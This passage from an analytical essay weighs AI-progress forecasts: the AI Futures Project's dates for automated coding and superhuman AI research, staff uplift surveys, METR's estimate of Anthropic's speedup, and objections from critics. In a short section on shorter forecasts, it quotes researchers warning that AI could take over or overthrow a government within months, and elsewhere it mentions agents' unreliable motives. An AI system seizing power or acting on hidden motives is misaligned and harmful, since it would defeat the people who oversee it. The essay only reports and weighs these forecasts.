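The right-hand side is f expressed as odds. Kwa assumes that f rises along an S-shaped logistic curve as effective compute grows. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, multiplied by improvements in the efficiency of algorithms. The odds of a logistic curve grow exponentially, so the gain from AI does too, if effective compute keeps growing at a steady rate. In this model, Kokotajlo's 2x means AI does half the work, and his 20x means it does 95%.

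We can also check the doubling time against Kwa's assumptions. He assumed that in January 2026 algorithms were improving fivefold a year and computing power was growing 2.6-fold, so effective compute was growing 13-fold. With his range for how quickly capability turns into automation, the gain doubles every 5 to 14 months, and the middle of that range is about 9. Kokotajlo's five months is at the fast end. Kwa's inputs are educated guesses too, and he built the model in about 15 hours.

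### Biased answers and the growth rate

Much of the evidence for a short doubling time comes from Anthropic staff's reports of their own uplift. The group uses a reported uplift of 1.25x in September 2025 and 4x seven months later. The gain over 1x therefore grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. But Mythos Preview, the subject of the later poll, was well above Anthropic's long-term trend. The group therefore treated the model as if it had arrived when the trend would have reached its level, which lengthens the doubling time to about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly out of deference to Greenblatt and Eli Lifland, who both thought uplift was growing more slowly.

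Staff probably exaggerate, but the AI Futures Project argues that this doesn't distort the estimated growth rate unless the exaggeration has increased substantially. Any constant proportional error in the gain cancels out. If everyone reports twice the true gain, for example, the true gains were 0.125 and 1.5, still a twelvefold rise.

If people overstated the gain twofold at first and fourfold later, the true gains were 0.125 and 0.75, a sixfold rise. The doubling time would then be 2.7 months instead of two. After the adjustment for Mythos Preview, it would be a little under five months, almost exactly Kokotajlo's figure, so his forecast already allows for exaggeration that doubled in seven months. Exaggeration may well have grown, because better agents lead people to take on more projects like the scientist's website, which are counted as many hours of work but are worth only a few.

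The cancellation also fails if people exaggerate their total uplift, rather than just the gain, by a constant percentage. If every answer is 20% too high, the true uplifts were 1.04x and 3.33x, the gain grew 56-fold, and it doubled every 1.2 months, which is faster than the answers suggest. Because the first answer is so close to 1x, a small error in it changes the ratio a lot. The developers in METR's first trial believed their uplift was about 1.25x when it was 0.84x. If the first true uplift here was also below 1x, the gain started below zero and has no doubling time.

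If the group had started instead from an August 2025 poll, in which a broader set of Anthropic staff reported 1.5x, the same adjustment for Mythos Preview would have given a doubling time of about five months. The 1.25x was the median among people selected as the top 30 users of Claude Code, while the 4x was an average over 130 people in research teams. Anthropic also says the later question was about output, which may differ from coding speed. So the twelvefold rise doesn't show how any one group's answers changed.

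METR's (2026) survey of technical workers used the same wording for every year. Its medians of 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026 imply that the gain above 1x doubles about every seven months, while the 2.5x that respondents expected for March 2027 implies a doubling time of 20 months. Starting from 2x in March 2026, AC would arrive in August 2028 at the first rate and in mid-2033 at the second. Neither date is a serious forecast, because most respondents don't work at leading AI companies and they were estimating the value of their work rather than their coding speed. But the five-year difference shows how much the arrival date depends on whether the recent rate continues.

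A bias that leaves the growth rate intact still affects the starting level. If the true uplift is 2x and staff report 4x, they overstate the gain threefold (300% instead of 100%), and a forecaster who believes them will predict AC eight months too early.

### Revenue and a rescaled scenario

The group also forecasts AC from revenue. It assumes that the leading AI developer's annualised revenue rises tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), as it has so far. The forecaster then guesses what that revenue would be when the company first had an AC. In August, ECI was rising by about 15 points a year, which would mean tenfold annual revenue growth, but the forecasters used five- to sevenfold because they expected a slowdown.

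Suppose the company earns $50 billion a year now and would earn $1 trillion at AC. The wait is about 16 months with tenfold annual growth, 20 months with sixfold growth and 29 months with the 3.5-fold growth typical of OpenAI. Anthropic had been growing tenfold partly by taking customers from rivals, and Todd asked whether it could keep that up once it had most of the market. The revenue at which a company would reach AC is also very uncertain. A company with an Automated Coder might keep it for its own researchers, as Anthropic at first withheld Mythos Preview from general release. It would then reach AC at a much lower revenue than a company that sold it to everybody.

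Kokotajlo's other check compares real events with *AI 2027*, the scenario his group published in April 2025. The group estimates how fast events have moved relative to the scenario and stretches the remaining timeline to match. In August it put the pace at 70–90% of the scenario's, depending on which measures it used and how it averaged them. At 75%, AC would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% in early 2028. Both dates imply that the scenario reaches AC about 20 months after publication, since 20/0.75 gives 27 months and 20/0.6 gives 33.

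The measures behind the average vary widely. Uplift was much further behind the scenario than the other measures, partly because the group had since lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping researchers when the scenario began. A forecaster who used only uplift, the measure closest to AC, would get a much later date. The least accurate prediction was about public attention to AI, which has little to do with how fast the technology improves.

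### Agreement between methods

Kokotajlo was struck that the methods based on time horizon, uplift and revenue gave nearly the same date for AC. He had guessed the inputs without working out the results, so he thought the methods had agreed independently. He became slightly more confident in the date, and moved it one month earlier because of the comparison with *AI 2027*.

Each of the three methods sets only the level of capability that AC requires. The same model then calculates when AI will reach that level, using the same assumptions about chips, staff and algorithms. If effective compute grows more slowly than the model assumes, all three dates move later. The same person also chose the inputs for all three methods. The group admits that its members may have been subconsciously biased toward confirming their existing views, and that Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results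 before choosing his inputs for that method. By the formula for correlated sources, if the three estimates' errors had a correlation of 0.5, together they would carry only as much information as 1.5 independent estimates.

The agreement is some evidence about the thresholds, because a one-year horizon, a 20x uplift and a particular revenue could easily have fallen in different years. But it doesn't test the rate of progress, because the methods all assume the same one. Two older models by Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson went wrong in their assumed rate, according to a retrospective quoted in a comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions*. They were close on how much companies would spend and how cheap computation would become, but they assumed algorithms would improve by 30% a year when the real figure was 200%.

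The three forecasters also disagreed with each other far more than Kokotajlo's methods did. Their August forecasts for AC assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
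| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Each forecaster adjusted the model's results to reach these dates. Lifland moved his later to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and for shortages of training data. An earlier model had given December 2028 for a similar milestone when his own median was 2030, and he now thinks 2030 looks more accurate. Halstead thought the model's 70% chance of AC by January 2030 was too confident and lowered it to 60%, partly because coding agents' poor judgement and unreliable motives might limit uplift even as their technical skill improved.

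### The November revision

These forecasts lasted less than three months. METR then estimated that Anthropic's pace had about doubled and that AI caused about 80% of the increase, so AI's extra help had multiplied the pace by about 1.7. Lifland and colleagues built their November update around this multiplier. If the same 80% applies across METR's plausible range of 1.3x to 3x, the multiplier could be between 1.2x and 2.1x.

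Speeding up all AI progress by 1.7x is much harder than making researchers 1.7 times as productive. Redwood Research gives a fuller version of Greenblatt's approximation, in which about a third of progress comes from larger training runs, and faster researchers don't speed up that part. With a fixed amount of computing power for experiments:

overall pace = 2/3 × (researcher uplift)^0.55 + 1/3

A pace of 1.7x then requires a researcher uplift of about 3.7x, compared with about 2.6x if one ignores training runs. In April, Greenblatt had guessed 1.55x.

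Kokotajlo's August forecast, the most aggressive of the three, had put the chance of an AI-driven speedup of 1.7x or more by November 2026 below 4%. The result also put this measure five months ahead of *AI 2027*, though in August the world had seemed to be behind the scenario. Lifland and colleagues examined several possible reasons the model failed but reached no firm conclusion. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project had made a change that now looks unfortunate, moving full coding automation three to five years later than in its previous model. It did so largely because it expected AI to speed up research less before that point, but METR found a large speedup while people were still making the main decisions.

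Lifland and colleagues then forecast the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in several ways:

| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's self-reported uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how automated its research tasks are | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
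| Davidson's simple model of AI improving its own software | During 2027 |
| Full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7x speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The first method assumes that research taste, the skill of choosing what to try, keeps improving at its recent rate. It gives two dates, one that allows for uncertainty in the inputs and one that doesn't. The self-report method gives the latest date, even though it starts from the figures most likely to be inflated. Davidson's model applies only if AI can keep accelerating its own progress through better software, without more chips.

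For the last row, the group simulated many possible futures and discarded those that didn't match METR's estimate of a 1.7x speedup. When it also required a speedup of 1.2x in May 2026, SAR came later, because progress in the remaining runs was growing more slowly. This is a sound way to learn from evidence if some of the runs resemble the real world. But very few runs had a speedup as large as 1.7x, and in most of those AI was already close to SAR. If Anthropic sped up for a reason the model leaves out, the filter will wrongly favor runs in which SAR is near. The filter also treats 1.7x as exact, though METR's range is wide.

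Most of the other methods also rely on data from Anthropic, so their agreement on 2027 should be discounted like the agreement in August. The group concluded that SAR would probably arrive in 2027. It gave a 35–65% chance that TED-AI, which matches top experts at nearly all mental work, would arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

A reader can accept most of this reasoning and still get a lower number. Suppose there is a 60% chance that METR's estimate is about right and that METR interprets it correctly. If SAR has a 70% chance of arriving in 2027 in that case and a 15% chance otherwise, the overall chance is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.15, or 48%. These inputs are illustrative, but the result is close to that of thezvi, who puts the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat under 50% and would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to it existed by the end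 of 2028.

### Shorter forecasts

Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, predicted very rapid progress very soon and said AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes him as seeing "a reasonable chance" of a mass-casualty disaster or the overthrow of the government within six months. It also quotes Cotra, of METR, as writing that some of the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year.

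Their concern is a feedback loop in which each model speeds up work on the next. The figures Lifland and colleagues used for their filter show how quickly such a loop could run. If AI sped up progress by 1.2x in May and 1.7x in November, the gain rose from 0.2 to 0.7, doubling every 3.3 months. Another year at that rate would make progress almost ten times as fast as it would be without AI. Two points are a very weak basis for a trend, and both are uncertain. If the May figure was really 1.4x, the doubling time would be more than seven months and the speedup a year later about 3.1x. According to Mother Jones, most people in the AI safety community still think the most extreme risks are more likely a few years away than a few months.

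### Longer forecasts

Kwa's February model gives a median of 2032 for automating more than 99% of AI research and development. It has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Project's model, and he deliberately made several of its assumptions conservative. The model assumes that AI never automates everything and that no automated task can substitute for one that people still do, and it doesn't use the time horizon. Even so, he thinks any reasonable model will predict a superhuman AI researcher before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. He wrote this nine months before METR's findings about Anthropic, so although it shows that a fairly cautious model can still give early dates, it doesn't show what that model would predict with the new evidence.

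In April, Greenblatt's median forecast for AC was four years away. He tentatively thought it would fall to 1.3 years if Anthropic's uplift were truly 4x, mostly because he would have learned that AI was further along than he had realised, rather than because he would expect faster progress afterwards. METR's estimate implies an uplift of about 3.7x by his formula. If he applied the same rule in November, he would expect AC around early 2028, somewhat later than the AI Futures Project's dates for SAR, which is a harder milestone.

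The economics writer Karthik Tadepalli, who had earlier written an explainer largely endorsing METR's findings, now doubts that the uplift is anywhere near that high. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute as the cause of the acceleration, but not faster growth in experimental compute. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. By Greenblatt's formula, doubling the pace of progress takes a researcher uplift of 5.3x if experimental compute stays on trend, but only 3x if it is twice the trend. This matters for the date because better AI can keep raising uplift, while a company will eventually run out of chips to move from other uses to experiments.

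His other argument compares the value of AI with that of compute. By Greenblatt's formula, the 7x uplift used in Tadepalli's explainer implies that Anthropic should prefer losing 91% of its experimental compute to losing its AI. When OpenAI asked its researchers, the median one would have given up 30% of the team's compute to keep the best models. With the formula's exponents of 0.55 for uplift and 0.45 for compute, that implies an uplift of 0.7^(−0.45/0.55), or about 1.3x, and a speedup of overall progress of only about 1.1x.

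OpenAI's question seems much better than an emoji poll because respondents had to name something they would give up. But the alternative was GPT-5.2, one of the models that had impressed programmers the previous winter, rather than working without AI. So the 1.3x measures only the improvement over GPT-5.2. If GPT-5.2 already provided 1.5x, the total would be about 2x, which is Kokotajlo's August figure for coding. Tadepalli's argument is a good reason to reject 7x but a weaker reason to settle near 1.3x.

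OpenAI's progress on benchmarks had also sped up only slightly. Tadepalli adds that Google DeepMind caught up with its rivals' public models during 2026, which would be strange if the company with the best internal AI already improved fastest. He concedes that Google may still be behind on unreleased models. Naam cites an analysis in which the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration, though they leave open how much came from AI.

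Naam's main objection, that agents do much worse on real research than on benchmarks, greatly affects the time-horizon method. He puts the 80% horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks at 16 minutes in October. Reaching a working year from there takes almost 13 doublings, so at four months per doubling, AC arrives in early 2031. If the horizon instead keeps growing as slowly as it seems to have grown since March, when it was about 13 minutes, AC arrives around 2051. The 2031 date is more credible, because the 2051 date relies on a tiny change in a noisy estimate, and the 50% horizon on the same tasks grew much faster. But even 2031 may be too late. People who already know a codebase need less time than the newcomers METR hires, so the horizon required on this scale might be as little as a tenth of a working year, which would bring AC forward to about the end of 2029.

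Some critics accept that progress in coding has been fast but reject it as evidence of general ability. Marcus wrote in May that success on software tasks doesn't show that a model can do most of what people can do in the same number of hours, such as watching an unfamiliar film and discussing its plot sensibly. He thinks much of the recent improvement came from tools such as code interpreters and automatic checks, which work best where a program can verify the answer. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof in September showed that the improvement wasn't limited to software, but answers in mathematics are also unusually easy to check.

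This objection does little to weaken a forecast of AC, which only has to write software. It weakens a forecast of SAR more, because judgments about research ideas are harder to check, and a forecast of TED-AI most. Tadepalli makes a related point about the step from SAR to TED-AI. METR studied how much AI was helping AI research, so its findings can't show whether an automated researcher would soon master other fields, where AI companies may have to collect new data from the outside world. Someone who already expected that step to be slow has no reason to change their mind because of METR's report, and could forecast SAR in 2027 and TED-AI well into the 2030s.

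The economist Benjamin Moll objects to extrapolating further, to explosive economic growth. In Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026), he suggests that AI insiders predict such growth because they generalise from their own part of the technology industry. Explosive growth also needs customers who will keep spending on whatever AI makes cheap and enough demand to absorb the extra output. An AI company could replace its researchers with AI even if neither condition held.
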